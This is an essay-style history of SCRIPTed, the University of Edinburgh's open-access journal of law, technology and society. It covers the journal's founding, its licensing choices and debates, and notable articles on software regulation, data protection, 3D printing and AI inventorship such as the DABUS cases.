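# SCRIPTed: the University of Edinburgh's open-access journal of law, technology and society

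## Founding, student editors and free access, 2003 to 2015

SCRIPTed is an online journal of law, technology and society, run by postgraduate students at Edinburgh Law School. Its first issue appeared in March 2004, and it is free to read. It is the journal of the SCRIPT Centre, the school's research centre for intellectual property and technology law. In the early years its editors spelled the name SCRIPT-ed. The journal's website defines its field as law, society and technologies "in the broadest sense", which allows it to cover medical law and drug patents as well as software and data protection. It publishes full articles, analysis pieces, reports and book reviews.

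Most academic journals earn their money from subscriptions bought by university libraries, so readers without access to such a library often meet a paywall. Open-access journals are free to read. Many charge authors instead, and those that charge neither readers nor authors are usually called diamond open access. SCRIPTed is a diamond journal, with no fee to submit, process or publish an article. Authors can also publish in a subscription journal and post a copy of the manuscript in a free online archive. Advocates call this self-archiving, or green open access, and they call publication in an open-access journal gold, as the journalist Poynder (2017) explains.

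SCRIPTed combined student editing with peer review. Students ran the journal, and referees assessed the full articles. Academic journals typically use peer review, in which editors send a manuscript to experts in the subject, usually two or more, who advise whether to publish it and what to fix. In the double-blind version, neither the author nor the reviewer learns who the other is. In North American law, however, the usual journal is the student-edited law review, where law students choose and edit the articles. A common complaint about these reviews is that students know too little to judge a professor's argument, and SCRIPTed's use of referees partly addresses it.

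### The founding

In 2003, two Edinburgh professors, Lilian Edwards and Graeme Laurie, had the idea of an online journal as part of the centre's work, with students as editors on the North American model. This account comes from Andrés Guadamuz, an Edinburgh lecturer who became the journal's technical editor in 2004, and who described its origins on his blog, TechnoLlama, in January 2012. He credited the use of student editors with the journal's long life, because volunteers did a large part of the work. He was writing from memory almost a decade later, but nothing in the contemporary record contradicts him. On 18 March 2004 Guadamuz (2004) told a mailing list of internet researchers that the centre had "just launched" the journal.

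SCRIPTed's website dates the centre to 1 April 2002, while Creative Commons (2008), a nonprofit that writes standard copyright licences and worked with the centre on them, gives 1998. The dates refer to different events. In 1998 Edwards, Laurie, Hector MacQueen and Charlotte Waelde set up SCRIPT to bring together Edinburgh's work on intellectual property, information technology law and medical ethics. In 2002 they won funding from the Arts and Humanities Research Board (later Council) and used it to open the Research Centre for Studies in Intellectual Property and Technology Law. An earlier announcement by Creative Commons (2005) distinguishes the two, calling SCRIPT the directors' "earlier research centre". The journal's website uses the name SCRIPT for the centre opened in 2002.

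The first issue of SCRIPTed (2004) ran to 226 pages. It contained seven peer-reviewed articles, and the journal's archive page, *Vol. 1 No. 1 (2004)*, also lists three analysis pieces and two book reviews. Erik Alsegård wrote about drug patents after the Doha Declaration, the World Trade Organization's 2001 statement on patents and public health. Other authors wrote about less conventional trade marks, the medicinal knowledge of indigenous communities, open source software, and damages for the cost of raising a healthy child born after a negligent sterilisation. The editors published their welcome message in thirteen languages, including Gaelic, Japanese and Sinhalese.

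In *Welcome Message*, MacQueen (2004) jokingly wished the journal qualities taken from intellectual property law: "not obvious" is a test for a patent, "skill and labour" an old test for copyright, and "capable of distinguishing" a test for a trade mark. He hoped to see the journal at the top of the "Google hit list" and called it a "student-led and written journal", though not all the contributors were students. J. K. Mason, who wrote the sterilisation article, was a professor, Waelde was one of the centre's directors, and Guadamuz, a lecturer, wrote both an editorial and a book review.

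The journal soon drew outside notice. *A New IP/IT Journal Is Born* (Rodríguez Arguijo, 2004), a short welcome posted on the intellectual property blog IPKat on 2 April 2004, noted that the journal was free and that referees had assessed its articles. The refereeing mattered because a free website with a university's name on it could easily have been a newsletter.

### From a home-made licence to Creative Commons

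Even when an article is free to read, other people need permission to republish or translate it, apart from limited exceptions such as fair dealing, because copyright arises automatically when someone writes it. A traditional journal asks the author to transfer the copyright to the publisher, which then decides how others may use the article. With an open licence, the author keeps the copyright and gives everyone permission in advance, on stated conditions.

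SCRIPTed took the second course from the start, with its own licence. Guadamuz introduced the SCRIPT-ed Open Licence (SOL) in the first issue, in a two-page editorial titled "Why SOL?". The notice under MacQueen's welcome names MacQueen as copyright owner and places the text under the SOL. It does not give the licence's terms, but later articles linked to a web page that did. The same licence notice also appears outside the journal, on a paper about open source licences that the World Intellectual Property Organization hosts (Guadamuz, 2003).

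The SOL was a new licence, although Creative Commons had offered standard ones since 2002. It may have been written partly for fun. In a 2014 TechnoLlama post, *Academic publishers draft and release their own open access licences*, Guadamuz described himself as someone who "once drafted an open access licence for fun", most likely meaning the SOL. Creative Commons also had no version for Scots law in March 2004, and would not have one until the end of 2005.

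People at the centre helped to create Scottish versions of the Creative Commons licences. In December 2004 a team in Oxford was drafting a British version, and Jonathan Mitchell, a Scottish barrister, objected on the project's mailing list. He pointed out that the draft was called a UK licence but sent every dispute to the courts of England and Wales. In English law a promise generally binds only if the other side gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration. Scots law has no such rule, so a licence that requires nothing from the reader can still work as a contract there. Rules on third parties and remedies also differ. Guadamuz (2004), in *What's the point?*, backed Mitchell's call for a Scottish team, ruled himself out because he was Costa Rican, and proposed MacQueen as leader. Creative Commons launched the Scottish licences in December 2005 with MacQueen and Mitchell as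 joint leads.

Two years later, the journal replaced the SOL with a Creative Commons licence as the default for all new articles. Guadamuz announced the change when introducing the sixteenth issue, the fourth of 2007. The issue's PDFs are dated September, but Creative Commons' report of the change, *SCRIPT-ed Journal Licenses Content with CC* (2007), is dated 28 December. The issue opened with *SCRIPT-ed Redux: New Challenges, New Directions*, an editorial by two of the journal's editors, Harmon and Abel (2007). The issue's cover showed the dome of the university's Old College against binary code, on a grey background representing the Scottish sky.

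They chose the BY-NC-ND licence, which lets anyone copy an article and pass it on, provided they credit the author (BY), do not do so commercially (NC), and do not distribute an altered version (ND). Authors still kept their copyright. Readers no longer had to study a document written for one journal, since the same terms covered a great deal of other work on the web. By 2010 the journal's notices named the Scottish version of the licence, which its own centre had helped to adapt.

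BY-NC-ND is one of the stricter Creative Commons licences. An introduction for librarians and publishers, *Creative Commons licences*, notes that the founding definitions of open access, written before these licences existed, allowed commercial reuse and adaptation, and so match the plain Attribution licence, CC BY. A teacher may photocopy a SCRIPTed article for a class, but a volunteer who wants to publish a Spanish translation has to ask first, even though the journal greeted its readers in thirteen languages. According to the website, readers may also use the articles for "any other lawful purpose" without asking, which sounds broader than what the licence allows.

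The Scottish version did not last long. In his 2014 post, Guadamuz complained that there were too many open licences and gave this as a main reason why Creative Commons stopped making national versions with its fourth edition. SCRIPTed's archive now uses that international edition, even for articles that first appeared under the SOL.

### The 2007 exchange on copyright and research

In the same year the journal published an argument about open access. Kevin Taylor, intellectual property director at Cambridge University Press, opened it in June with a four-page opinion piece, *Copyright and research* (2007). Kevin Smith, who wrote on scholarly publishing for Duke University's library, summarised the case in *A Civil Debate about Open Access* (2007), writing that publishers fear losing revenue if open access becomes the norm. Smith found Taylor's advice on copyright policy sensible, "even enlightened",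 and thought only his fears about open access poorly founded.

Andrew Adams, who called himself an "archivangelist", a preacher of self-archiving, replied in the next issue. In his article, also headed *Copyright and research* (2007), he accused Taylor of treating books and research articles as the same product. Book authors usually expect some payment, but researchers do not expect any for their articles, so a paywall protects none of their income and loses them readers. Adams also argued that academics have a moral duty to circulate their work as widely as possible to the public in return for the unusual freedom they enjoy. In a passage that the classics blog Stoa reprinted, he warned against allowing "the tail of academic publishing to wag the dog of academic communication".

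The distinction between books and articles was immediately challenged on a mailing list where Stevan Harnad, the best-known advocate of self-archiving, had praised Adams's reply. Harnad (2007), in *Copyright and Research*, called the reply a "devastating critique", though he added that Cambridge University Press already had an exemplary policy on letting authors post their papers. Harold Thimbleby, a computer scientist at Swansea, objected to the idea that academics work for free. Harnad answered that nobody had said so. Universities and funders pay for the research, he argued, and authors give away the article because their careers depend on other people reading and using it. Harnad's answer is sound, but it does not settle Taylor's worry, because someone still has to pay for organising peer review even if authors lose nothing.

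Jan Velterop took up that point in the last issue of the year. He was director of open access at the commercial publisher Springer, writing in a personal capacity, and he thought both earlier authors had missed what copyright does in journal publishing. Velterop (2007) argued in *Copyright and Research* that researchers hardly need a publisher to put a text online, since that is cheap and easy. They need proof that their peers have accepted the work, and the journal's name supplies this "badge of acceptance". Organising the badge costs money, so authors give the publisher their copyright in return, which gives it an exclusive product to sell by subscription.

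Velterop saw nothing improper in this barter, but he thought it was failing both authors and publishers. Authors lost readers, and publishers' rights became less exclusive as free copies spread and funders began to require them. He also worried that articles were increasingly valued by how often people used them, which could tempt publishers to reject good work in little-read fields. He proposed paying publishers in "the real thing: money" so that they could give the articles away.

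He complained that Adams never explained how copyright impedes access, but his own article contains the explanation: exclusive rights limit circulation when a publisher has to sell them. Two Edinburgh authors, Waelde and McGinley (2005), had described the same mechanism in the journal two years earlier, in *Public Domain; Public Interest; Public Funding*. They observed that scientists assign their rights to publishers, who publish for "those who can afford access", even though copyright does not protect the facts and ideas that make a scientific paper valuable.

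Harnad said in October 2007 that 62% of publishers already allowed authors to post their final, peer-reviewed drafts immediately. At most publishers, then, copyright did not prevent authors from posting these drafts. For the remaining 38%, Harnad suggested that authors email copies to anyone who asked, and the need for this workaround suggests that copyright did restrict access. The 62% figure counts publishers that gave permission and does not measure how many authors used it.

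SCRIPTed is a useful test of Velterop's remedy. It published peer-reviewed articles without taking copyright or charging authors a fee, so a journal doesn't strictly need to do either. It relied on students who gave their time and on what Guadamuz called "immense support from the funding side". A small law journal can operate this way, but it is much less clear whether a large scientific publisher could.

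Later events support those who saw copyright as a serious obstacle. In 2017, Poynder argued that the open-access movement was missing its goals mainly because it had underestimated copyright. Funders and universities have since tried to address the problem before publishers acquire exclusive rights. According to the education technology body Jisc, UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder, requires a Creative Commons licence on articles from work it funds if they were published after April 2022. The University of Edinburgh (2024) tells its authors to declare, in every submission to a peer-reviewed journal, that their accepted manuscript carries a CC BY licence, and it permits no delay in releasing the manuscript after publication. An Edinburgh author in SCRIPTed may therefore release the manuscript on freer terms than the journal's own version.

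### Output, a new website and the question of credit

In mid-2010 Findlay Stark, a doctoral student finishing a year as managing editor, reported in *News From The Scripted Offices* that the journal had published 262 items in a little over six years (Stark, 2010). They comprised 98 articles, 73 analysis pieces, 13 reports and 78 book reviews, so full articles made up more than a third of the total and book reviews 30%. The editors used the categories very differently. In Stark's issue, the articles came from a workshop on stem cell research held near Geneva in November 2009, while the five analysis pieces were about zombies. He also thanked "tens of thousands" of readers, but this was a count of website visitors and is weak evidence of how many scholars used the work.

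In January 2012 Guadamuz moved the journal off the university's servers and onto WordPress, the blogging software. He believed SCRIPTed was among the first journals to run on it. Open source journal software already existed, but he judged WordPress mature enough for the job, and he found he could paste articles in straight from Word. The back catalogue took longer because he had little time to move it. Authors could already submit in Spanish, and when a reader proposed a Spanish edition, Guadamuz liked the idea but thought it unlikely without volunteer editors from a law school.

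In the post announcing the move, Guadamuz also complained that mainstream academia seemed to ignore projects like this one, that people did not regard an online journal as equal to a printed one, and that his countless hours of editing fitted none of the categories in which universities count work. He had an interest in saying so and gave no figures. Smith, who worked in scholarly publishing at Duke, provides some outside support. He admitted in 2007 that he had not heard of SCRIPTed until he came across Taylor's and Adams's articles, more than three years after its launch. He then judged it "an excellent publication", if those two articles were a fair sample.

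Guadamuz also called the journal's sustainability "still an important question". A university record attached to a 2010 *Review of Reinventing Data Protection* shows that the centre's research-council project ended that June, five months after he wrote.

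## Articles on code, robots and data protection, 2004 to 2015

Many of the articles that SCRIPTed published in its first decade deal with the gap left when engineers change a technology after legislators have written rules for it. Some include guesses about technologies that had barely arrived.

### Software as a regulator

The American law professor Lawrence Lessig held that law, social norms, markets and the way the world is built all constrain what people do, and that online the last of these is code, meaning software and hardware. Copy protection on a film disc, for example, stops people copying it, whereas a copyright statute only threatens them with a claim for damages. In an essay of January 2000, *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, he warned that people who think of liberty as freedom from government would overlook this new form of regulation. Chun, in *Controlling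 Code*, adds that code, unlike law, needs no one to enforce it, and that only people with technical skill can get round it. A judge can also hear an excuse, such as a teacher's right to show a clip, but copy protection blocks the teacher as well as the pirate.

Zhu Chenwei (2004), in *In Code, We Trust?*, accepted that code regulates and argued that it should also emancipate. Zhu thought this second role had been neglected because law and markets increasingly operated in a "normative vacuum", without a moral standard to guide them. As evidence that code could free people, Zhu cited the digital commons, the stock of software and other works that anyone may use and build on.

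But the commons depends on law as well as code. Much free software comes under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets people change a program but requires them to pass on the same freedom if they distribute the result. That condition has little effect unless courts uphold it. The same issue of SCRIPTed (2004) carried Julian Höppner's analysis of the first court decision on whether the GPL was valid.

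*On Software Regulation* (Wagner, 2005), an American article published a month later, raises a harder problem for Zhu. It treats code as a complement to law rather than a substitute for it. A record company with no legal right against copying has a reason to build stronger digital locks, and that reason weakens as its rights grow. Loosening the law could therefore leave users with more restrictive software. In practice, rights holders have often had both legal rights and digital locks, because American law has forbidden breaking many of those locks since 1998.

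Governments have since used code much as Lessig feared. University of Cologne's *Rule by Algorithm* (2026) describes the health codes that China used during the pandemic, when a change of colour on a phone could take away a person's freedom of movement. People had no court or police decision to appeal against and could not see how the algorithm worked. Diver (2022), in *Digisprudence*, looks for features that designers could build into software to make its power over users legitimate. The idea these works share is Lessig's, so its spread does not show how widely Zhu has been read. Ten years after Lessig's book on the subject, a critical essay in Cato Unbound, *What Larry Didn't Get* (2009), called the book's influence difficult to overstate.

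Christopher Marsden's *Net Neutrality and Consumer Access to Content*, published in SCRIPTed's last issue of 2007, is about a regulator with a commercial motive. Net neutrality is the principle that an internet service provider should not discriminate between the content and services its customers use. A provider that also sells telephone calls might slow down a rival's internet calls, and the customer would notice only a bad line. The usual European answer was that regulators needed only to keep the market open to competition, because a customer who disliked one provider could switch to another.

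Marsden suspected that this was "not the whole story". He asked whether providers had a reason to make content companies pay for better delivery, if necessary by degrading the ordinary service, and whether a provider could discriminate abusively without dominating its market. The second question matters because competition law mostly restrains dominant firms. Switching providers helps customers only if they can tell who is slowing their traffic and another provider behaves better.

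Providers reply that some discrimination is useful, because a short delay harms a video call but not an email, and that charging for priority could help pay for the network. The European Union's 2015 regulation on open internet access forbids providers to block or slow particular services, but allows reasonable traffic management and some specialised services. It covers providers of any size, including those that are not dominant, and so addresses the gap that worried Marsden. In the United States, the communications regulator adopted rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and tried to restore them in 2024, but an appeals court struck them down in January 2025.

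### Contracts over data and searches of computers

In the same issue, Colette Cuijpers asked whether people should be able to bargain over their personal data. Directive 95/46/EC, the European data protection law of 1995, set out the protection that member states had to provide. Lawyers generally assumed that the resulting national rules had to be mandatory, so that no contract could set them aside. The alternative is a default rule, which applies unless the parties agree otherwise. For example, if a bookshop had to delete old records of what its customers bought, a default rule would let a customer give up that protection in return for a discount.

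In *A Private Law Approach to Privacy; Mandatory Law Obliged?*, Cuijpers contested the assumption that privacy rules are mandatory, which she regarded as the main source of resistance to a private law approach. She pointed out that whether the rules are mandatory affects freedom of contract, and that the question also involves how fundamental rights relate to one another and how far the European Union may harmonise this area of law. If the assumption was wrong, lawyers could move on to discussing whether contracts would protect privacy better in practice. Her abstract leaves that question open.

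In an article in Chinese in the same issue, DeLiang Liu went further towards a market in personal data. Liu proposed giving people property rights in the commercial value of data that identifies them, and having property rights alone cover data with no bearing on personality.

Unequal bargaining power is a problem for both proposals. A customer can rarely change a company's standard terms, and cannot easily predict what a harmless record will reveal once the company combines it with others. European law mostly reflects this objection. The Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since 2009, makes data protection a right in itself, and the General Data Protection Regulation replaced the directive in 2018. But a 2019 directive also gives consumers contractual remedies for faulty digital services that they receive in exchange for personal data, though its preamble states that such data is not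 a commodity.

Abel and Schafer (2009), in *The German Constitutional Court on the Right in Confidentiality and Integrity*, an eighteen-page analysis piece, explained a 2008 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. The court had examined a North Rhine-Westphalia law that allowed the state's domestic intelligence agency to enter computers secretly. With such access, an agency can watch a person use the computer and copy what is stored on it.

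The Federal Constitutional Court recognised a "fundamental right to protection of the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems", according to the English headnotes to its *Judgment of the First Senate of 27 February 2008* (2008). Confidentiality means that outsiders do not read the data, and integrity means that they do not tamper with the system. The court derived the right from the general right of personality, which rests on the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and the free development of personality. It did not pass a law, although Abel and Schafer's abstract describes this as "new legislation".

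According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the judges reasoned that people now need computers to develop their personalities, and that monitoring a computer allows far-reaching conclusions about its user. Existing rights left gaps, since the secrecy of telecommunications protects messages only in transit and the inviolability of the home does not protect a laptop on a train. Germans already had a right to informational self-determination, which gives them a say over the collection and use of their data. The court thought this right was not enough, because someone who gains access to a whole computer obtains a vast body of data at once and need not collect any more.

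Despite the new right, the state may covertly enter a computer if facts point to a specific danger to an exceptionally important interest, such as someone's life, bodily safety or liberty. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the North Rhine-Westphalian provision partly because it was too unclear. Opponents of state hacking could fairly complain that the court set terms for the practice instead of banning it.

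Later rulings kept the right and defined its scope. In a case about the federal police, the Federal Constitutional Court treated intruding into a computer as comparable in seriousness to intruding into a home. The Federal Constitutional Court (2021) held that companies and associations can generally rely on the right too, except to the extent that it rests on human dignity. In August 2025 it published another decision on police spyware. The internet industry association eco welcomed that decision in *Ruling on State Trojans* (2025) for bringing "long-overdue legal certainty".

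The German judges did not draw on SCRIPTed, but other academics cited the journal's analysis of the 2008 decision. Within the year, Bendrath, Hornung and Pfitzmann (2009) referred to it in *Surveillance in Germany* as a sign that the decision had attracted notice abroad.

### Legal argument, lonely robots and zombies

The editors also wanted more on artificial intelligence, so they invited the Dutch computer scientist Henry Prakken onto the advisory board. They had already published *A Modest Proposal for Annotating the Dialectical State of a Dispute* (Loui, 2008), on drawing legal arguments as diagrams. Prakken then wrote an editorial, *AI & Law on Legal Argument* (2008), in which he asked why twenty years of clever research had produced so little that lawyers used.

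Rule-based systems did work. They hold a regulation as a set of conditions and conclusions, for example that a claimant who lives alone and earns less than a certain sum receives a benefit. Prakken reported that public offices used such systems widely, and that they reduced errors by officials who did not know all the rules or were confused by complicated ones. The systems have trouble when the rules do not settle a case, because lawyers then argue from precedents, principles and purposes, and each side attacks the other's case.

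Researchers had modelled this kind of argument in detail. The designer of the well-known HYPO system imagined an advocate who types in the facts at short notice and gets back arguments for both sides, with supporting precedents. No law firm used such a system, because someone first had to put a lot of legal knowledge into a form that a computer could process. Prakken called this the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck".

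Prakken therefore recommended software that contains no legal knowledge and helps people set out their own reasoning. An investigator could use it to link each theory of a crime to the evidence for and against it. Magistrates in Ontario had used one such program, Araucaria, to draft decisions, and liked using its lists of critical questions as a checklist. Critics could answer that this avoids the bottleneck by leaving the hard thinking to the user. Prakken's evidence of demand was also thin. It included calls from police officers and from a civil servant who wanted to buy a research prototype that Prakken's group was developing. Prakken admitted that practitioners expected more than his field could deliver.

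Large language models have since removed much of the bottleneck, because they can read judgments in ordinary language and draft both sides of a case. Formal models are still useful. In 2023 a New York court fined lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and a system that has to tie every argument to a real precedent would guard against that. Prakken had once feared that his field would die without practical results, but it survived. *Computational Models of Legal Argument*, a later survey he wrote with Bench-Capon, Atkinson and two others, traces the field's techniques for generating, evaluating and using arguments.

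Other pieces on machines were looser, such as *Robots Bowling Alone* (2007), a six-page analysis piece in which Koepsell asked how technology was affecting human companionship. The title recalls *Bowling Alone*, Robert Putnam's book on the decline of American clubs and civic life. Koepsell began with the "12:00" flashing on video recorders whose owners were afraid to set the clock. He argued that even people at ease with their gadgets felt a "creeping alienation" as things moved too fast and face-to-face relationships took second place.

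A flashing clock may only show that the clock is badly designed, and people also use technology to keep in touch. Devices now set their own clocks, but people still worry about technology's effect on companionship. Koepsell relied on anecdotes, while Sherry Turkle's *Alone Together*, reviewed in American Scientist (2011), offered evidence. It examined how people respond to actual robots and found that people were willing to consider them as friends and even romantic partners.

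The editors' taste for speculation was most obvious in the five zombie pieces of 2010. One concerned AI, and Neil Stephens wrote another on laboratory-grown meat. Stark explained that the journal did not usually give its articles or analysis pieces a theme, so the editors had made a special effort. Shawn Harmon, the editor-in-chief, defended their interest in "the fantastic, the speculative or even the creepy". Stark thought zombies in popular culture raised issues the journal often discussed.

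The editors kept material about zombies out of the peer-reviewed section, but that section had also published speculative work. In a 2009 article, Peter Jenkins used virtual worlds such as *World of Warcraft* as a model for investment treaties. The science fiction writer Cory Doctorow had written the editorial for the issue containing Zhu's article. This openness risked whimsy, but it suited a journal whose authors often had to write before there were any cases to discuss.

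### Printing a spare part at home

In *The Intellectual Property Implications of Low-Cost 3D Printing*, Bradshaw, Bowyer and Haufe (2010) asked what would happen if people could copy household objects as easily as documents. The kind of 3D printer they discussed follows a design file, laying down melted plastic in thin layers. The cheapest conventional machine then cost about €12,000. Bowyer, an engineer at Bath, had started the RepRap project, which gave away designs for a printer that could make many of its own parts from about €400 of materials. He therefore had a stake in the answer, though the legal analysis grew out of Bradshaw's master's dissertation.

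The article follows Bridget, who owns a car made by an imaginary company, Acme. She makes a design file for the cap of the windscreen-washer reservoir so that she can print a spare, and puts the file online. Dave, who runs a garage, downloads it, prints a cap and sells it to a customer. The table gives their legal position under United Kingdom law as it stood in 2010.

| Right | Bridget prints a cap for herself | Dave prints a cap and sells it |
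|---|---|---|
| Registered design (the look of a product) | No infringement: the Act exempts private, non-commercial copying | No infringement: the cap's shape has to fit the reservoir, so the law does not protect it |
| Unregistered design right (an original shape, without registration) | No infringement: the right covers only commercial copying | No infringement: the shape is commonplace and has to fit |
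| Copyright (artistic works and design drawings) | No infringement: a cap is not a work of art, and making an object from its design drawing is lawful | No infringement, for the same reason |
| Patent, if Acme has one on the cap | No infringement: private, non-commercial use is exempt | Infringement |
| Trade mark, if the cap bears Acme's name | No infringement: she is not trading | Infringement |
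| Passing off (misleading customers about who made the goods) | No liability: she misleads nobody | Liability, if he passes it off as Acme's and Acme loses trade |

Dave can solve his trade mark problem by leaving Acme's name off the cap and labelling it as suitable for an Acme car.

If Bridget's friend Charlie prints copies of a test-tube stand for the school where he works, to avoid buying more, he infringes the stand's registered design, because use in a school is not private. If only unregistered design right protects the stand, he may copy it as long as the school's use is non-commercial.

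Copyright had no general exemption for private use, so printing a phone cover with a recent cartoon character on it would be an infringement, even at home. But copyright covers fewer solid objects than one might expect. For example, the courts held that the Stormtrooper helmets from *Star Wars* were not sculptures, because their maker had not created them as art.

The law on sharing files was less certain. Bridget could post a file she had made by measuring the cap, but copying Acme's own file would infringe its copyright. If the part were patented, posting even her own file might count as supplying others with the means to infringe. Bradshaw and colleagues thought a court or Parliament might have to settle the point. The downloaders' intention to use the file privately would not protect Bridget.

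The main weakness of the article's reassuring conclusion is that the exemptions suited a world in which few people could make such things. A leading textbook, *Copinger and Skone James on Copyright*, expected the freedom to copy designs for non-commercial use to cause few problems for that reason. If millions of people owned printers, manufacturers would press for stricter law. The article countered that narrowing the exemptions would require a change to a European directive and would harm people's right to repair what they own. Digital locks would also do little to help manufacturers, since Bridget works from the object and doesn't need Acme's file.

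The article had listed war-gaming figures among the things people might print, and such figures led to an early dispute. In 2011 a hobbyist, Thomas Valenty, designed some in the style of the game Warhammer, and the file-sharing site Thingiverse removed them after the game's owner complained, according to Open Rights Group's *Unravelling 3D Printing and Intellectual Property Laws*. Bradshaw himself later wrote in SCL's *3D Printing Legal Update* that private printing would not infringe design rights but "often would infringe" copyright in more artistic objects.

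The law has since become stricter in places. In 2010, copyright in many mass-produced artistic designs effectively ran out after 25 years, so Bridget could have copied an old cartoon mug. The United Kingdom abolished that rule in 2016. The European Union's 2024 design reform gave owners of registered designs control over files for making their products, but it kept the exemption for private, non-commercial acts, so Bridget can still print her cap.

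*The intellectual property implications of low-cost 3D printing* has better evidence of outside use than the other articles. The University of Bath's record of it lists 2,792 downloads, and a University of Exeter research project on the subject cited it in its plans. A design law blog run by MARQUES, an association of trade mark owners, called it "thought-provoking" in the year it appeared. Guadamuz also praised it on TechnoLlama, in *The IP implications of 3D printing*, but he was the journal's technical editor and so not a neutral judge.

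## Articles on artificial intelligence and data protection, 2016 to 2026

In December 2016 SCRIPTed published 76 pages on artificial intelligence and intellectual property. CREATe, a British research centre for copyright and the creative economy, had organised a series of workshops on the subject that ended with an essay competition. TrademarkNow, which sells software for checking trade marks, proposed the competition, helped to pay for it and sat on the panel. Entrants had to say how AI would change the practice of intellectual property law.

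Marcella Favale and three colleagues at Bournemouth University won first prize for a study of what video game developers thought of digital locks, also called digital rights management. According to their abstract in SCRIPTed (2016), earlier research had covered consumers but hardly covered content creators. Shamnad Basheer, an Indian law professor, came second with a courtroom play. Erica Fraser, a master's student at Edinburgh, won the student prize. Burkhard Schafer, a co-author of the journal's 2009 piece on the German computer ruling, had supervised Fraser's dissertation, so he left the meeting while the other judges discussed it.

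Schafer also wrote the editorial, in which he argued that AI both produces creative works and uses them. A program that composes music has to learn from existing music, so the law must cover both who owns the output and whether the developer may use the input. Schafer asked whether anyone with a right to read a work should also have a right to mine it for data. A 2019 European Union directive largely granted that right, allowing people with lawful access to a work to mine it unless the owner opts out.

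Schafer wrote that only the United Kingdom had an explicit rule for computer-generated works, although Ireland, India and New Zealand had similar rules. He worried that the UK rule was too generous to works that take almost no effort. He also expected AI to compete with lawyers and put pressure on their hourly billing.

### Computers as inventors

A patent gives its owner exclusive rights in an invention, usually for up to 20 years, in return for publishing how it works. The invention must be new and not obvious to a skilled person in the field. In *Computers as Inventors*, Fraser (2016) asked what happens to this bargain as computers do more of the inventing.

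She started with software that only writes descriptions. A service called Cloem generated variants of a patent's claims, which define what its owner controls, by rearranging phrases and swapping in synonyms or antonyms. An art project, All Prior Art, recombined text from the American patent database and published the results online. Both aimed to stop others from patenting obvious ideas, since nobody can patent what someone has already published.

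Most of the text was nonsense, but an accidental description of a real invention might block a later patent. The European Patent Office treats a web page as public if a keyword search can find it and it stays online long enough. But Fraser cited an English ruling that information may be "so submerged" in a document that it is not really available. She saw a particular danger in fields with a finite number of possibilities. For example, a powerful program could list every possible antibody structure, and then nobody could patent a new one. But the list would not reveal which antibody treats which disease, so patents on medical uses might still be possible.

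Inventors were already using AI. NASA's engineers designed a satellite antenna with genetic programming, in which software combines and mutates the best designs of each generation until one meets the target. The antenna had an odd shape that no engineer would have guessed, and it outperformed known designs. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, built a "Creativity Machine" that disturbed the connections in one neural network to produce new ideas and used a second network to pick out the valuable ones. The machine helped design the crossed bristles of a toothbrush.

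People still set the goals in these projects, so patent offices had a human to name as the inventor. Fraser was more concerned about obviousness. She argued that an invention should count as obvious in law if an ordinary engineer with standard software could have reached the same result, even if its inventor did not use a computer. Otherwise, patents would reward inventors for not knowing about the available tools. Fraser accepted that her approach would put people who invent without AI at a disadvantage.

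As an example of a machine inventing alone, Fraser imagined a probe in deep space that loses contact with Earth, designs a new antenna and prints it on board. She thought such inventions should qualify for patents because the people who build computers respond to incentives, even though computers do not. Sceptics she cited argued that no extra incentive is needed when a machine can produce thousands of inventions at low cost, and that its owner could use patents to shut competitors out of a whole field. Fraser thought the law could deal with this by shortening patent terms or raising the standard for granting patents.

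The remaining issue was the form on which every applicant must name an inventor. Patent offices could look for a human indirectly involved, such as the programmer, treat the computer as a legal person, or stop asking for an inventor's name. Fraser preferred to name a human only where there was a reasonable candidate, and to presume that the computer's owner also owned the patent.

*Artificial Invention* (Basheer, 2016) presents the same dispute as the script of a trial. Basheer recalled in SpicyIP's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* that he wrote it to make legal learning more fun and tried it out on students at Nirma University in Gujarat, playing the judge himself. In the script, a user called Maverix asks an AI assistant, Servix, to help with his writer's block, and Servix discovers that very low sounds can make people more creative. Artifix, the company that built Servix,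 and a group that campaigns for machines both want the patent.

Judge Jurix rejects all their claims. Maverix only posed the problem. If Artifix owned whatever Servix invented, parents and teachers could claim the work of their children and pupils. Servix cannot be the inventor because the law does not accept a machine as one. The invention therefore belongs to everyone, as Maverix wanted, and he had already published it on his website. Jurix adds that legislators should think again.

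Basheer gives the most radical argument to an academic expert, Professor Knottix, who says that machines will soon do most of the inventing, so courts should ask whether another machine could easily have produced the same thing. By that standard, hardly anything would deserve a patent. Jurix refuses to use it because a machine is not a "person skilled in the art". This objection doesn't apply to Fraser's version of the argument, because her skilled person is a human with a computer.

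### DABUS

From 2018 Thaler applied in many countries for patents on a food container and a flashing warning light. He named an AI system called DABUS as the inventor, which brought the same problem before real judges. Ryan Abbott, the law professor who led the legal campaign, had set out the theory behind it in *I Think, Therefore I Invent* (2016), three months before Fraser's article appeared. He argued that a computer sometimes meets the requirements for inventorship when no person does.

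Nearly every patent office and court refused to accept DABUS as an inventor. An American appeal court ruled against Thaler in 2022, as did the United Kingdom's Supreme Court in 2023. Tech Observer's *Can AI be inventor* also lists refusals by the European Patent Office, Taiwan, New Zealand and Germany. However, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted a version in 2024 that named Thaler as the inventor and added that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention. An Australian judge ruled for Thaler in 2021, but an appeal court reversed the decision the next year. South Africa granted a patent, but its patent office does not check whether an invention is new or obvious, so the grant carries little weight.

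The Indian Patent Office refused Thaler's application on 15 April 2026. It held that an inventor must be a person who can hold and transfer rights, and that owning the AI system does not make up for the lack of such an inventor, as the European Commission's IP Helpdesk reported in *India's Patent Office Rejects AI as Inventor in Landmark DABUS Decision* (2026). Intepat's *AI Inventor in India* notes that the office also refused the application for lack of an inventive step, so naming a human inventor would not have saved it.

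Borthakur (2026), in *The Thaler Decision in India and the Crisis of Anthropocentric Patent Theory*, finds the refusal of Thaler's patent application defensible under India's Patents Act of 1970 but thinks it exposes a theory of invention limited to human minds. Borthakur calls it a contradiction that India promotes innovation with AI while its patent law assumes a human inventor. The contradiction is mild as long as people who invent with AI's help can still obtain patents, but it would matter much more if AI regularly produced valuable inventions to which nobody had contributed enough to qualify as an inventor.

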